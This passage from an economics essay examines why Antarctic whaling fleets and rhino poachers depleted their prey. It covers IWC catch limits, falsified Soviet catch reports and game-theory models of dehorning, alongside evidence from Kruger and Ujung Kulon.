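| **This fleet keeps 12 boats** | 750 | 695 |
| **This fleet adds a boat** | 769 | 710 |

The fleets face a prisoner's dilemma over boats. Adding a boat is the better choice whatever the others do, so every fleet adds one and earns 710 instead of 750. The fleets kill 15,000 units in every case, so the extra boats only make the season close earlier. Sparing a whale does not save it either, because another fleet can kill it before the season closes.

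The example resembles the 1957/58 season, when 20 expeditions with 237 catchers took 14,850 units. Most companies had agreed to limit their catchers to about 12 per factory, but the Soviet fleet had not joined the agreement and brought 25. If each expedition's catch had been exactly proportional to its number of catchers, the Soviet fleet would have taken about 1,570 units. Holt puts its catch at about 1,600, while some other expeditions took only about 500.

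| Season | Limit (units) | Expeditions | Catchers | Catch (units) | Catch per catcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949/50 | 16,000 | 18 | 216 | 16,059 | 74 |
| 1951/52 | 16,000 | 20 | 270 | 16,006 | 59 |
| 1957/58 | 14,500 | 20 | 237 | 14,850 | 63 |
| 1962/63 | 15,000 | 17 | 201 | 11,306 | 56 |
| 1963/64 | 10,000 | 16 | 190 | 8,429 | 44 |
| 1965/66 | 4,500 | 10 | 128 | 4,089 | 32 |
| 1970/71 | 2,700 | 6 | 86 | 2,470 | 29 |

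Between 1949/50 and 1951/52 the companies increased their number of catcher boats by a quarter but caught no more whales. The boats were also becoming larger and more powerful, so their number understates the growth of the fleet. In 1955/56 the hunt opened on 7 January and closed on 4 March, so the expensive factory ships could process Antarctic baleen whales for only eight weeks of the year. Another rule barred them from processing baleen whales elsewhere for a year afterwards. They could still process sperm whales, which did not count towards the catch limit.

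A low enough limit would have protected the whales even if the fleets raced for them. But the race made a low limit harder to agree on, because companies needed large catches to pay for their expensive ships. In 1955 the scientists thought the whales could sustain a catch of about 11,000 to 12,000 units. They recommended 14,500 for the time being, because they thought governments would reject a sharper cut. The IWC chose 15,000.

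The convention also let any government exempt itself from a decision by objecting within 90 days. In 1958 all five countries with Antarctic factory fleets objected to a limit of 14,500 units, so the limit went back to 15,000. In 1963 a scientific committee that included Holt reported that the fin whales could sustain a catch of only 5,000 a year, or 2,500 units. Governments considered limits of 4,000, 10,000 and 12,000 units. According to Holt, many who preferred 4,000 voted for 10,000 because they expected at least three whaling countries to object to the lower number, which would have restored the limit of 15,000.

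### Quotas for each country

In 1958 Britain proposed that the whaling countries divide the catch among themselves outside the IWC. They soon agreed to give the Soviet Union 20%, but spent more than three years arguing over the rest. Norway and the Netherlands left the IWC in 1959 and later rejoined. The Netherlands wanted to know its share before it would accept a lower total, because it had only one expedition and, unlike a country with many ships, could not adjust to a smaller catch by keeping some at home.

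The five countries signed an agreement in 1962. By then Japan had bought ships and their quotas from Norway and Britain, and its share had risen to 41%. Norway had 28%, the Soviet Union 20%, the Netherlands 6% and Britain 5%.

National quotas removed the reason to add boats, so when Japan bought Britain's last expedition in 1963, it sent no more fleets south than the year before. Buyers now wanted an expedition mainly for its quota and often scrapped the ships or used them for something else. Britain, Norway and the Netherlands also received money from the sales for reducing or giving up their hunting.

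The agreement came too late for the whales. In its first season the limit was still 15,000 units, and only Japan caught its full share. The other fleets could not fill their quotas, so the quotas did not restrain them, and they kept hunting until the last legal day. By 1966/67 the limit for the three remaining countries was 3,500 units. They took 3,511, divided exactly as they had agreed, and all stopped before the official closing date. The countries were no longer racing each other for a shared limit, but few whales remained.

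### False catches from the Soviet fleets

Dividing the catch among countries depends on each country reporting its catch accurately. Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate in *Too Much Is Never Enough* that Soviet whalers killed 534,119 whales worldwide and left nearly 179,000 of them out of their reports to the IWC. Their work draws on formerly secret industry reports and interviews with former whalers and scientists.

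| Soviet catches in the Antarctic, 1946–86 | Reported | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Blue and pygmy blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |

In two seasons from 1959 to 1961, two Soviet fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks. Shore stations in Australia and New Zealand then closed because too few whales were left to catch. The Soviet Union reported taking 18.5% of all whales killed in the 1961/62 Antarctic season, close to the 20% it had claimed as its share, but it actually took 28%.

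Production targets, more than profit, drove these catches. The state planning committee set the targets without regard to how many whales there were, and crews who met them earned bonuses of 25 to 60% of their salary. The next year's target was often the catch they had just achieved. Most workers who fell short could easily lose their jobs. The Soviet state was the sole owner of these fleets, but it rewarded the current year's output and gave whalers no credit for animals left alive. Killing a protected whale was therefore rational for a crew, even when it made the next season's target harder to reach.

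The fleets also knew they had rivals. When Soviet scientists or whalers asked about the illegal catches, they often heard that every country was cheating and that a whale they spared would only profit a capitalist. Each hunter in the prisoner's dilemma could give the same reason for killing. In one Soviet report, inspectors complained that no reprimand or fine could stop crews from killing undersized whales and nursing mothers, "because otherwise the plan target would not be met".

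Other governments suspected cheating, though Ivashchenko and Clapham think they were probably unaware of its scale. Whalers from several countries, including Japan, also submitted false data. Scientists could see this in the reported lengths of baleen whales, some of which the whalers had "stretched" on paper to reach the legal minimum. The whaling countries agreed in 1963 to place observers on each other's ships, but did not do so for nine years. At one point the Soviet Union refused to accept observers until the others revised the national shares, while Japan refused to discuss the shares until the Soviet Union accepted observers.

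The false figures also weakened any threat of retaliation, which works only if hunters can tell who cheated. A country that saw fewer whales could not know whether the limit was too high, the scientists had miscounted or a rival had broken the rules. In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets reported many of the female sperm whales they killed as males. The IWC concluded that hunters were taking too many males and lowered the minimum length to encourage them to kill more females, which were already severely depleted.

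Observers did not stop the cheating completely. Soviet whalers illegally killed at least 17 blue whales in the first year of the observer scheme, according to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*. A catcher crew would radio ahead so that someone on the factory ship could distract the observer, and half an hour was enough to cut up the whale. But large-scale illegal hunting ended after 1972, so observers evidently made cheating harder.

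### Whale oil and its substitutes

Whale oil became cheaper as the whales disappeared, which suggests that rarity did not drive the hunt. The price fell from about £85 a ton in the mid-1960s to £49 in 1968, when the fleets were struggling to find fin whales. Manufacturers turned whale oil into margarine and soap, and they could use soya and other vegetable oils instead. As with buffalo hides, the animals' rarity gave buyers no reason to pay extra.

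The price of whale oil did rise later, to £114 in 1970 and a record $550 in 1974. But this was many years after blue whales had collapsed, and vegetable oils were also becoming much more expensive in the early 1970s. The price then fell sharply before recovering to $450 in 1977. Whale numbers could not have changed that quickly, so the wider market for fats better explains these swings.

As Japan turned to whale meat, oil prices became a poorer guide to what the hunters earned. Meat sales gave Japanese fleets a reason to keep whaling after low oil prices had made it unprofitable for Norway. The price of sperm whale oil, an industrial product with a separate market, rose from £60 a ton in 1967 to $850 in 1977. Neither case shows that buyers paid more because a species was rare. Japanese consumers could eat fin, sei or minke whale instead of blue whale, so the price of meat need not have followed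 the number of blue whales.

### Blue whales and the hunt for fin whales

Fleets could keep hunting blue whales as they became rare because catching fin whales covered the cost of the trip. Without fin whales, rising search costs should have stopped the hunt, at a steady price, well before only a few hundred blue whales were left. In 1956 scientists suggested limits of 1,500 blue whales and 26,000 fin whales a season. That was about six blue whales for each of the 257 catchers that had worked the previous season. Each boat had averaged 58 blue whale units that season, so blue whales alone could have supported only about a tenth of the fleet.

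A blue whale was worth two fin whales and, once found, took only one chase. Gunners also earned more for it, and Holt lists early bonuses of 80 kroner for a blue whale and 50 for a fin whale. The blue whale unit did not discourage crews from choosing the rarer animal. It set no separate limit for each species, so the season stayed open as long as the fleets could fill their total with fin and sei whales.

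This opportunistic exploitation probably explains much of the last stage of the decline. Antarctic factory fleets took about 2,200 blue whales between 1961/62 and 1978/79, compared with 89,500 fin whales, although these figures omit some of the illegal Soviet catch. Some of the killing was more deliberate. Japan opposed a full ban in 1963 because it particularly wanted to hunt pygmy blue whales, a smaller subspecies that fleets could seek out in its feeding grounds farther north.

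Separate limits for each species would have dealt with the problem directly. Scientists asked for them repeatedly from 1954, but the IWC kept the blue whale unit until 1972. It first tried opening the blue whale season later than the fin whale season. In 1963 it banned blue whale hunting in most of the Antarctic, and in 1965 it extended the ban to the whole Southern Hemisphere. The countries that had objected to earlier protection then withdrew their objections. By then so few blue whales remained that the fleets lost little by giving them up.

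### What a single owner would have done

The idle boats are strong evidence of rivalry, since a single owner would not pay for 270 catchers to take what 216 could. But one owner might still have killed most of the whales. According to Holt, Clark found that the most profitable plan was to deplete the stock steadily, though more slowly than was technically possible. Hunting at full speed would require too many ships, each of which could last 20 years or more.

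Rough figures for fin whales illustrate the difference between impatience and rivalry. Suppose the Antarctic has room for 400,000, their maximum growth rate is 8% a year, and hunting stops paying at 40,000. By Clark's rule, an owner with a discount rate of 5% would keep about 133,000 whales, and one with a discount rate of 10% about 86,000. Under open access, hunters would leave 40,000. The impatient owner with a discount rate of 10% would therefore remove most of the whales, and rival hunters would remove more than half of the rest.

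In a 1972 analysis of whaling, the economist Michael Spence made a similar calculation for the blue whale. He found that the most profitable plan was to stop hunting blue whales for about nine years, until there were some 67,000, and then kill only the yearly surplus. By his figures, the whaling countries were giving up profit by hunting as they did. *Optimal Consumption of Resources* cites the analysis as an example of what happens when nobody charges users for a shared resource.

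However, Spence's growth formula makes small populations recover far too fast. With it, about 1,600 blue whales become more than 3,600 in one year, although a female usually has a single calf every two or three years. Branch's study found that the population was growing by about 7.3% a year. If growth began at that rate and slowed as the habitat filled, the population would take about 55 years to reach 67,000, which could then support a catch of roughly 3,500 a year.

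If prices and hunting costs stayed the same, that future catch would be worth about as much as 4,800 whales today at a discount rate of 5%, so an owner with 1,600 would still wait. At 10%, it would be worth fewer than 200, and the owner would do better to kill all 1,600 now if they were cheap enough to find. Spence's result therefore supports rivalry as the explanation only if whalers were patient or blue whales bred much faster than they do.

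The scientists who advised the IWC in 1963 may have made a similar mistake about fin whales. They estimated that a ban would let the stock recover in about 11 years and then support 20,000 kills a year, compared with 5,000 at the time. On those figures, a ban would be worthwhile at any discount rate below about 13%. But Holt later called the scientific advice of this period highly over-optimistic, and if recovery takes longer, a ban is worthwhile only at lower discount rates.

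Clark and Lamberson (1982), in *An economic history and analysis of pelagic whaling*, trace the depletion to the industry's expansion after factory ships arrived in 1926. They credit the IWC with limited but growing success, leading up to a new management policy in 1975. By 1980, governments had banned killing most species of baleen whales. This history fits rivalry well, because the fleets expanded before anyone had an enforceable share of the future catch. It does not show that a single owner with the same ships would have kept the whales at their original numbers.

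The decline of the bowhead in the eastern Arctic is harder to explain by rivalry alone. Allen and Keay estimate in *Bowhead Whales in the Eastern Arctic, 1611–1911* that about 52,500 adults lived between Greenland and Spitsbergen in 1611. In *The First Great Whale Extinction*, they argue that hunters had nearly wiped out the whales by 1828 because British whalers became much more productive after 1750.

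Allen and Keay (2004), in *Saving the Whales*, asked whether a regulator who cared only about the profits of the early Dutch whaling industry would have saved the bowhead. Under assumptions common in fisheries models, the regulator would have done so, and the whalers would also have earned more. But Allen and Keay consider those assumptions implausible, and under more realistic ones no regulation could have both raised profits and preserved the whales. In that case, a treaty that merely ended the rivalry would not have saved the bowhead, and governments would have needed a reason other than profit to preserve it.

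Maximizing profit does not always deplete a stock. *Economics And The Resumption Of Commercial Whaling* (Conrad and Bjorndal, 1991) modeled minke whales in the Northeast Atlantic and found that hunting would be unprofitable under some plausible costs and prices, which would leave about 82,000 adults. Even with a high price and efficient boats, the most profitable plan kept 51,000 to 59,000.

### Paying the fur sealers to stop

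Governments had already solved a similar problem with the northern fur seal. Most bred on the Pribilof Islands in Alaska, where American hunters could kill surplus young males and leave the females alone. Canadian and Japanese sealers hunted the same animals in the open ocean. They could not easily tell the sexes apart in the water, so they killed many nursing mothers, whose pups then starved on land. Many of the seals they shot also sank before the sealers could collect them.

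In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, acting for Canada, banned commercial sealing at sea. In return, Canada and Japan each received 15% of the skins taken on the American and Russian islands, without having to send out ships. The United States therefore kept 70% of the skins from its islands, the Pribilofs. Japan also had a small breeding colony and gave 10% of its skins to each of the others.

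Unlike the whaling quota, the payments changed the incentive to hunt. A country that broke the treaty risked losing its share of the skins, and that share grew as the seals recovered. The four countries also banned imports of skins taken at sea, which made it harder for outsiders to profit. The herd recovered from a few hundred thousand at most to well over a million by the 1940s. Japan left the treaty in 1941, but the four countries signed a similar one in 1957.

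According to Holt, American officials had the success of the fur seal treaty in mind when they proposed whaling rules in 1938. They suggested closed areas and limits for separate parts of the Antarctic. But they refused on principle to assign shares to countries or fleets, even though shares had given each country a reason to stay in that treaty.

Whales would have been harder to share than seals. The United States and Russia controlled the beaches where the seals bred, so they could count the seals and harvest them cheaply. Nobody had such control over whales' breeding grounds, and a whaler who left the agreement could still find whales in the open sea. Paying every country that might start whaling to stay out might also have encouraged more countries to threaten to build fleets.

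### What ended large-scale whaling

Hunters may give up whaling while whales are still plentiful. American whaling collapsed after about 1860, yet Davis, Gallman and Gleiter (1997), in *Natural Resources*, estimate that whalers of all countries killed only 8 to 18% of the original sperm whale population during the nineteenth century. Historians usually attribute the decline mainly to falling demand, as buyers switched to other products such as kerosene for lamps.

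Scarcity hurt Antarctic whaling before low oil prices did. In 1962/63 the fleets fell almost 3,700 units short of their limit, although most hunted until the last legal day. Britain sold its last expedition in 1963, and the Netherlands sold its last in 1964. Low oil prices then made it harder for Norway to continue, and it sent its last full expedition in 1967/68. Much of the industry had reached economic extinction, the point at which hunting no longer pays, but Japan and the Soviet Union continued by hunting smaller species and producing meat and sperm oil.

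Public pressure grew after populations of the largest whales had collapsed. In 1972 a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. The IWC refused, but replaced the blue whale unit with separate limits for each species and put observers on ships. More countries that opposed whaling then joined the IWC, and in 1982 they had enough votes to set all commercial catch limits at zero from 1986. This *moratorium* cannot explain the collapse of the blue whale hunt 20 years earlier, but it helped end most of the remaining whaling, including the Soviet hunt, which stopped in 1987. The age and running costs of the Soviet factory ships also played a part.

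Governments could exempt themselves from the moratorium by objecting to it, or issue permits to kill whales for research. In *Almost Saving Whales*, Hurd describes a compromise proposed in 2010 that would have allowed small commercial quotas in return for fewer kills overall. Campaigners opposed to whaling rejected it because it would have made commercial hunting legal again. Hurd thinks they treated the ban as all or nothing and gave up a chance to save whales. But the history of false catch reports also gave them a practical reason for caution, since illegal whale meat is easier to sell when some whale meat is legal.

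Norway objected to the moratorium and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. In 2024 its whalers killed 415 of the 1,157 minke whales the government allowed. The quota was too high to restrain them, so they evidently had other reasons to stop.

Japan kept whaling in the Antarctic under research permits until the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that its programme was not for scientific research. Japan started a smaller Antarctic programme the next year, then left the IWC in 2019. It now hunts commercially in its own waters. In 2024 it added fin whales to its catch and killed 30.

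Iceland rejoined the IWC in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium. Its only company hunting fin whales killed 24 in 2023 and none in the next two years. In December 2024 the government issued licences for five more years of hunting, but the company kept its ships in port the following summer and blamed low prices in Japan.

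## Rhino poaching as a test of what deters the final hunters

Whaling fleets needed factory ships, so governments could bargain with the few countries that owned them. A rhino poacher needs only a rifle, a machete and someone to buy the horn. Nobody can negotiate a quota with every possible poacher, so conservationists have to make poaching less rewarding.

### The last rhino in Vietnam

By the 1930s hunters had reduced the Javan rhinoceros to perhaps 40 to 70 animals worldwide. Biologists thought it had disappeared from Vietnam until 1988, when someone killed one in what is now Cat Tien National Park. *Lessons learned from the loss of a flagship* (Brook, Dudley and colleagues, 2014) reports that a survey in 1989 found signs of at most 10 to 15 rhinos across about 750 square kilometres. Ten years later, as farms spread into the forest, the survivors were using only 65 square kilometres. In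 April 2010 the last one was found dead, with a bullet in its leg and its horn missing. Genetic tests showed that all 22 dung samples from a survey that winter had come from this animal.

The effort of finding the last rhino did little to protect it. In 1989 there were 10 to 15 rhinos, or one for every 50 to 75 square kilometres, and the last rhino lived in an area of 65 square kilometres. A hunter therefore had about as much ground to search for the last rhino as for one of the original 10 to 15.

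The hunter also had little reason to fear arrest. The conservation group WWF had agreed with the park on 21 days of patrols a month from July 2009. Staff patrolled on 16 days in the first month and nine in each of the next two. Patrols then dwindled to nothing until March, while staff passed off data from the dung survey as patrol records. After the killing, investigators identified the type of bullet but did not pursue the case further.

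A single animal cannot breed, so sparing the rhino would not have improved anyone's future hunting. Killing it was therefore individually rational even for a hunter with no rivals. The killing probably did not require a rarity premium either. Brook and colleagues suggest that commercial hunters may have left Vietnam's last rhinos alone for a while because traders could easily get horn from abroad.

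### The killings in Ujung Kulon

The only Javan rhinos left live in Ujung Kulon National Park, at the western tip of Java. According to ABC News' *Indonesian police arrest 6 suspected poachers*, police believe that one gang has killed 22 of the park's rhinos since 2018 and another has killed four since 2021. The court found evidence for only ten of these 26 killings. Mongabay (2024) reports that the court attributed six to a gang led by a villager named Sunendi and four to a gang led by his brother.

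It is unclear how many rhinos remain. *African and Asian Rhinoceroses* (Ferreira, Baruch-Mordo and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimum of 50, but this comes from subtracting the 26 killings from an official figure of 76. Camera traps identified only 41 rhinos in 2022, when the government reported 80. One official counting method included any rhino seen in earlier years unless someone had found its body.

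Javan rhinos are hard to find, and in the 1980s a well-known wildlife photographer needed years to get a picture of one. Records that conservationists kept to protect the rhinos made them easier for the gangs to hunt. At Sunendi's house, according to the judges, police found maps of the rhinos' locations, camera-trap records of individual animals and details of the guards' movements. Mongabay's sources suspected a former patrol assistant of leaking this material, but the head of the park denied that insiders had helped.

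### What the horn sold for

The court case provides rare evidence of what poachers are paid. Four of the sales below are from court documents, and the May 2022 sale is from the indictment as described in Mongabay's *A single gang of poachers may have killed 10% of Javan rhinos* (2024).

| Sale of one horn | Price in rupiah | Approximate price in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 260 million | $16,100 |
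| December 2020 | 315 million | $19,500 |
| May 2022 | 280 million | $19,000 |
| August 2022 | 525 million | $32,500 |
| December 2022 | 200 million | $12,400 |

The last horn sold for the lowest price, so the price did not rise steadily as the rhinos disappeared. But five sales by one gang cannot establish a trend, and Mongabay does not give the horns' weights, so we cannot compare prices per kilogram.

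Older evidence is even thinner. Brook and colleagues quote a description of horns in the Malaysian trade as "probably worth their weight in gold", and more recent writers have compared horn with diamonds and cocaine. These comparisons don't show what hunters earned or whether prices rose faster than search costs.

Demand for rhino horn has changed for reasons other than rarity. By the mid-1990s most of the main consumer countries in Asia had banned the trade, and demand fell. It grew again in Vietnam in the 2000s as people became richer and a belief spread that horn cures cancer.

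### Recent poaching in Africa

Africa had about 22,540 rhinos at the end of 2024, 15,752 white and 6,788 black. Poachers killed 516 that year, or about 2.15%, the lowest rate since 2011. Ferreira and colleagues estimate that numbers hold steady if poachers kill 3.5% a year, and grow by 5% only if poachers kill 1.2% or less.

| Rhinos poached | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 420 | 352 | 230 by the end of August |
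| Kruger National Park | 88 | 175 | 114 by the end of August |
| Hluhluwe-iMfolozi Park | 198 | 63 | at most 29 by the end of August |
| Namibia | 91 | 43 | 24 by late September |

The South African figures for 2024 and 2025 come from *S. Africa's rhino conservation gains highlight need for sustained protection, says expert* (Ncube, 2026), and those for 2026 come from *SA’s rhinos population rises by nearly 5% in 2025* (Bega, 2026). Namibia's figures come from The Namibian (2026). South Africa's rhino population fell from 20,711 in 2010 to 14,389 in 2024, then rose to 15,096 in 2025.

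The African figures can help show what deters poachers, but they are little use for estimating what buyers would pay for the final horn, because these rhinos are not the last ones left.

### A poacher who finds a dehorned rhino

In 1989 Namibia began cutting off rhinos' horns to make the animals less valuable to poachers. A vet sedates the rhino and cuts above the growth plate, which leaves a stub of 5 to 15 centimetres. The horn grows back, so the vet has to repeat the operation about every 18 months.

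Lee and Roberts (2016), in *Devaluing rhino horns as a theoretical game*, ask whether poachers would spare a dehorned rhino. In their game, a manager decides how many rhinos to dehorn, and each poacher either kills only rhinos with full horns or kills any rhino. A full horn is worth H and a stub is worth S. Finding a rhino costs the poacher F, killing it costs T, and checking whether it has a full horn costs a selective poacher an additional D. These costs include the risk of getting caught.

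The table uses one of Lee and Roberts's examples, with H = 100, S = 10, F = 22, T = 4 and D = 2.

| | Rhino has its horn | Rhino is dehorned |
|---|---|---|
| **Selective poacher** | H − F − D − T = 72 | −F − D = −24 |
| **Poacher who kills any rhino** | H − F − T = 74 | S − F − T = −16 |

Killing any rhino is better in both columns. By the time the poacher sees the stub, the cost of finding the rhino is already spent, and killing it costs another 4 for a stub worth 10. If the manager has dehorned a share y of the rhinos, being selective pays only if

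y(T − S) > D.

In all four of Lee and Roberts's examples, a dehorned rhino's stub is worth more than it costs to kill the animal, so poachers never gain by being selective. Lee and Roberts mention that killing a dehorned rhino also saves the poacher from tracking it again, but they leave this out of their payoffs. Including it would make sparing the rhino even less attractive.

The manager pays for every dehorning but saves a rhino only if the poacher who finds it lets it live. The last few horned rhinos are also the most expensive to dehorn because they are the hardest to find. If poachers kill every rhino they find, the manager does better to leave the horns on. Lee and Roberts conclude that it is hard to make dehorning work unless horn loses nearly all its value.

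But a poacher can also stay home and earn nothing. In the example, a poacher who kills any rhino earns an average of 74 − 90y, which is negative once the manager has dehorned more than 82% of the animals. Lee and Roberts derive a formula for this threshold, but poachers in their game can choose only how to hunt, not whether to.

### How a strategy spreads among poachers

*An evolutionary game theoretic model of rhino horn devaluation* (Glynatsi, Knight and Lee, 2018) describes poachers who respond to each other, with more of them adopting whichever strategy is more profitable. The model assumes that the price of horn rises when poachers supply less of it, and that a manager who dehorns more rhinos has less money for security.

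A poacher stays in the park until they find a full horn. Poachers who kill every rhino they find, dehorned or not, also leave once they have N stubs, which together equal a full horn. Finding a rhino takes one unit of time, and finding and killing it takes τ. Each unit of time costs F(1 − y)^b, where b measures how much dehorning weakens security. A stub contains a share θ of a full horn. The price is P = HQ^(−a), where Q is the average amount of horn poachers take per rhino they find and a measures how strongly the price responds to Q. Poachers who also kill dehorned rhinos face an extra penalty, G.

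| Strategy | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Selective | (1 − y)P − F(1 − y)^b × [τ + y/(1 − y)] |
| Kills any rhino | (1 − y + θy)P − F(1 − y)^b × τ(1 − y^N)/(1 − y) − G |

If everyone is selective, Q is 1 − y. Selective poaching is then stable, meaning that a newcomer who kills any rhino earns less, if

τ(1 − y^(N−1)) > 1 + (1 − y)^(1−b) × [θH(1 − y)^(−a) − G/y]/F.

Slow, risky kills and a high penalty make this condition easier to satisfy, and valuable stubs make it harder. In one of Glynatsi and colleagues' scenarios, H is 25, a stub is 5% of a horn, F is 5, τ is 2, a is 2 and b is 0.99. With no extra penalty, selective poaching is stable until the manager has dehorned about half of the rhinos. By then the price has quadrupled, and a stub is worth the extra time and risk of killing for it. When 90% are dehorned, the penalty would have to exceed about 109, more than four times H, to keep selective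 poaching stable. If every rhino is dehorned, no penalty is enough, because a selective poacher would search forever for a full horn.

Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that dehorning can work only alongside a strong deterrent, such as heavier punishment or a better way to earn a living. However, much of the result depends on the price rule. When a is 2, dehorning 90% of the rhinos multiplies the price by 100. Such an increase is implausible for a single park, since poachers elsewhere supply the same buyers. If the price stayed at 25, selective poaching would be stable until about 95% of the rhinos were dehorned.

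This model also gives poachers no option to leave. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest adding one in future work and accept that dehorning every rhino could reduce poaching if poachers had a viable alternative.

### What happened around Kruger

Kuiper, Haussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Dehorning reduces rhino poaching*, tested dehorning in 11 reserves in and around Kruger National Park. Poachers killed 1,985 rhinos there between 2017 and 2023, about 6.5% of the population each year. Eight of the reserves dehorned 2,284 rhinos. Seven of these reserves each dehorned almost all their rhinos within a month or two: two reserves in early 2019, two in late 2019 and three in mid-2022.

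Managers had not chosen the reserves or dates at random, so Kuiper and colleagues looked for a sudden change in poaching when each reserve dehorned its rhinos. They estimated that poaching fell by 78% (95% credible interval 38 to 92%). A single unrelated event is unlikely to explain drops at three different times, and no other protective measure changed abruptly around those times. Using a separate model that covered all 11 reserves and ten other measures, they estimated a 75% reduction.

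Dehorning cost about $570 per operation and used 1.2% of the roughly $74 million that the reserves spent on protection between 2017 and 2021. Kuiper and colleagues estimate that it saved 70 to 134 rhinos in the following year, at a median cost of $7,133 each.

Poachers entered the reserves less often after dehorning, which challenges the assumption that a poacher is already in the park and only has to decide which rhinos to kill. In the first game's example, staying out is the best choice once more than 82% of the rhinos are dehorned, and these seven reserves had dehorned nearly all of theirs. The low cost of dehorning also casts doubt on Glynatsi and colleagues' assumption that it takes much money away from security.

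Kruger fits the first game better. In 2022 and 2023, only 50 to 55% of its rhinos had been dehorned recently, and poachers killed horned and dehorned animals at similar rates. Poachers killed 111 dehorned rhinos across the study, 107 of them in Kruger in those two years. Stubs and regrown horn were evidently worth taking once a poacher had found the animal. Even so, Kruger's overall poaching rate fell from 7.5% to 3.4% after dehorning.

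Some poachers may have gone elsewhere. Kuiper and colleagues cite evidence of a shift to Hluhluwe-iMfolozi. Ncube reports that poaching there then fell by two thirds in 2025, after dehorning and tighter security, while losses in Kruger nearly doubled. Displacement cannot explain the whole effect, because total poaching across the 11 reserves was lower when they had dehorned more rhinos. But no one knows how well dehorning would work if poachers had no horned rhinos left to hunt. The price of stubs would then probably rise, which would make Glynatsi and colleagues' warning more realistic.

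### Raising the expected penalty

A poacher also has to consider the *expected penalty*, which is the chance of being punished multiplied by the cost of the punishment. Poaching pays if the income exceeds the cost of the trip plus the expected penalty.

The reserves around Kruger made more than 700 arrests, yet Kuiper and colleagues found no clear evidence that rangers, dogs, cameras or other law enforcement reduced poaching. The data were too sparse to rule out a benefit. But corrupt staff can weaken enforcement by telling poachers where the patrols are, and courts often release suspects on bail. Dehorning lowers the reward for poaching even when staff are corrupt.

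The Ujung Kulon case shows how hard it is for even a long sentence to deter poachers. Sunendi received 12 years. The five horns sold for an average of about $20,000 each. If the seven gang members split the money equally, each got about $2,860 per horn. With a 5% chance of punishment for each killing, the expected penalty would exceed that share only if a poacher considered the sentence worse than losing about $57,000.

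Delay further weakens the threat of punishment. Prosecutors dated Sunendi's first killings to 2019, and police arrested him in November 2023. A poacher who discounts the future at 30% a year gives a punishment four years away about a third of the weight of an immediate one.

The judge who sentenced a Javan rhino poacher to 12 years gave the most weight to illegal gun possession, according to Mongabay's *Javan rhino poacher gets 12 years in record sentence for wildlife crime* (2024). Poaching alone carried up to five years at the time. International Rhino Foundation's *More Justice for Javan Rhinos* (2025) reports that six more poachers received 11 or 12 years in February 2025. A man who helped a trader communicate with a Chinese buyer got one year after the Supreme Court overturned his acquittal, according to Mongabay's *Indonesia convicts trafficking accomplice in a Javan rhino poaching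 scandal* (2025).

Intensive guarding may work better than long prison sentences. Brook and colleagues report that India's Kaziranga National Park had one staff member for every 0.7 square kilometres in 2013, while the part of Vietnam's Cat Tien National Park where rhinos lived had one ranger for every 11.5. India has more than 3,300 rhinos, and poachers killed nine of them between 2021 and 2024, less than 0.1% a year. The countries differ in many other ways, but India's record is strong evidence that law enforcement can protect rhinos.

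### Paying people who live near rhinos

A well-paid job can make poaching less attractive, because someone caught poaching would lose it. But if the job doesn't depend on living rhinos, a worker who expects to get away with poaching can have both incomes.

Sharing money from living rhinos addresses this only partly. Suppose a village of 500 people receives $5,000 a year for each living rhino. A villager who kills one loses $10 a year and might earn $2,860 from the horn. As in Lloyd's grazing problem, one person gains and everyone shares the loss. The payment is more likely to help by giving the other 499 villagers a reason to report the poacher.

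Trophy hunting can bring in much larger sums. Ferreira and colleagues report that a legal black rhino hunt sells for $170,000 to $250,000, and that Namibia allowed six between 2022 and 2024. They also describe a "Rhino Bond" that the World Bank launched in 2022, which raised over $150 million and ties investors' returns to growth in South Africa's black rhino population. These payments reward people for keeping a population alive, but they deter poachers only if enough of the money reaches those who might poach or inform on a poacher.

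### Private owners in South Africa

South African landowners can own rhinos and profit from tourists and trophy hunters. Crookes (2026), in *Trophy Hunting or Ecotourism?*, reports that the privately owned share of the country's rhinos rose from 25% in 2010 to 53% in 2021. Over roughly the same period, Kruger lost 75% of its white rhinos. Private farms lost 0.5% of their rhinos to poachers in 2020, although pandemic restrictions may have reduced poaching that year. Smaller properties are easier to guard, and owners spent about $2,200 per rhino on security in 2017, compared with $520 in the national parks.

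This protection is expensive. Suppose a rhino would sell for $20,000, about the auction price Crookes uses for a young bull, and the herd grows by 5% a year. That growth is worth $1,000 a year per rhino, but an owner with a 6% discount rate needs $1,200. Security costs another $2,200 a year, so each living rhino has to earn $2,400 a year beyond growth, or the owner would do better to sell it.

Some owners have given up keeping rhinos. The number of private farms with white rhinos fell from 423 in 2010 to 300 in 2019, and was still 300 in 2024. In a 2019 survey, 28% of owners were reducing their investment in rhinos and 15% were buying more.

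Owners who dehorn their rhinos also accumulate horn that they cannot sell abroad. African governments reported 85.1 tonnes of stored horn to rhino specialists. Most of it is in South Africa, where private owners hold almost half of the national stock. Guarding the horn is another expense, and South Africa reported the theft of 712 horns in 2024.

### Selling horn from living rhinos

Supporters of a legal trade argue that rhino owners could cut the horn, sell it and let it grow back. Like the vicuña's wool, horn would then give owners an income from living animals. It could also compete with poached horn and lower the price. Daily Maverick (2025) reports that critics say the trade ban encourages poaching.

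Africa's stocks of rhino horn could supply the illegal trade for 40 to 50 years at its recent rate. The stocks equal about 34,000 horns, assuming the average weight of about 2.5 kilograms that Ferreira and colleagues use for seized horns. They estimate that 676 to 853 horns a year entered the illegal trade between 2021 and 2023.

However, legal horn would have to lower the price a great deal to deter poachers. In Lee and Roberts's example, if no rhinos are dehorned, a poacher stays at home only when a horn sells for less than 26, about a quarter of its original price. Nobody knows how many more people would buy horn if it were cheap and legal.

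Opponents also expect smugglers to mix poached horn with legal horn, the same concern that arose over the 2008 ivory sale. Trophy hunting provides some evidence for this. Brook and colleagues report that Vietnamese nationals took part in South African hunts of doubtful legality as part of the horn trade, and that South Africa later stopped giving them permits. Vietnam recorded very little of the legal horn that arrived from South Africa.

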